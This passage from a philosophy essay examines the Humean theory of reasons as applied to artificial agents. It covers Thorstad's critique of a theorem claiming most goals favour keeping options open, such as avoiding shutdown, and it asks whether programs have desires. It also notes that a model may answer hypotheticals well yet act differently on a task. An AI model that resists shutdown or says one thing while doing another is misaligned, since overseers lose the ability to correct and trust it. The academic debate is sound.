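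Single-goal agents have no such scruples, so the example gives no reason to expect restraint from them. Thorstad's better point is that arguments about most possible goals don't tell us which goals real systems will have. He criticizes a theorem published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Roughly, the theorem is that if we start with any way of valuing outcomes and swap those values around in every possible way, at least as many of the results favour actions that keep more options open, such as avoiding being shut down, as favour the opposite. Thorstad asks us to replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can move about counting sheep but can never leave. The same theorem now implies that most of the rearranged values favour going there. If we believe this, we have an easy way to contain dangerous agents. If we don't, because a sophisticated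 agent would see that all these states are much alike, we shouldn't trust the original argument from counting options either.

He adds that a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her isn't lucky to lack the opposite preference, even though there are many ways to harm her. How an agent learned its values matters more than how many other values are possible. As evidence that modern systems learn better values, he reports that when he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly, it refused. This is weak evidence of how a system will act, because it can give the right answer to a hypothetical question and act differently when it has a task to complete.

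Thorstad's criticism matters much less for the Humean theory of reasons than for predictions of disaster. Someone who predicts disaster has to show that dangerous agents are likely, but a critic of the Humean theory only has to show that an agent with no weighty reason to help Katie is possible.

### Does the agent have desires?

Bostrom is mainly interested in what artificial agents will do, and he remarks that a system can fail to meet important normative standards and still be very powerful. But an agent can have a normative reason without recognizing it or being moved by it. The agent next to Katie might have a reason to call an ambulance and never discover it, because it hasn't worked out that the crew would find the faulty cable. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognize more of their instrumental reasons.

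A system might also be moved towards an end without having any reasons. Quinn's radio man may be an example, since Smithies and Weiss hold that he feels no attraction to what he does. If a program that calculates pi is like him, it has no desires in their sense. A Humean who accepts their account would then conclude that it has no reasons to help Katie, harm her or even calculate pi.

Schroeder's account, on which certain facts strike an agent as reasons because of what it desires, might give a different answer. A program could respond to facts about its power supply as Susan responds to the news about coffee, but it is unclear whether those facts would strike it as reasons or only cause it to change its behavior. Gallow wonders why smart technology should need desires at all, since we say only loosely that most of the technology that performs tasks for us wants things. Tarsney suggests that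 people will probably choose to build systems that act more and more like agents. In his example, a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model makes a plan, and the surrounding system carries it out and adjusts it. Such a system pursues an end, but the user's desire may be what explains why there is any reason to pursue it.

If the program has no desires, it is not an agent in the required sense, so it is no exception to the claim that every agent has a reason to help Katie. But the Humean theory does not rule out an agent that feels drawn to the next digit of pi and to nothing else, and such an agent would have reasons if Ronnie does.
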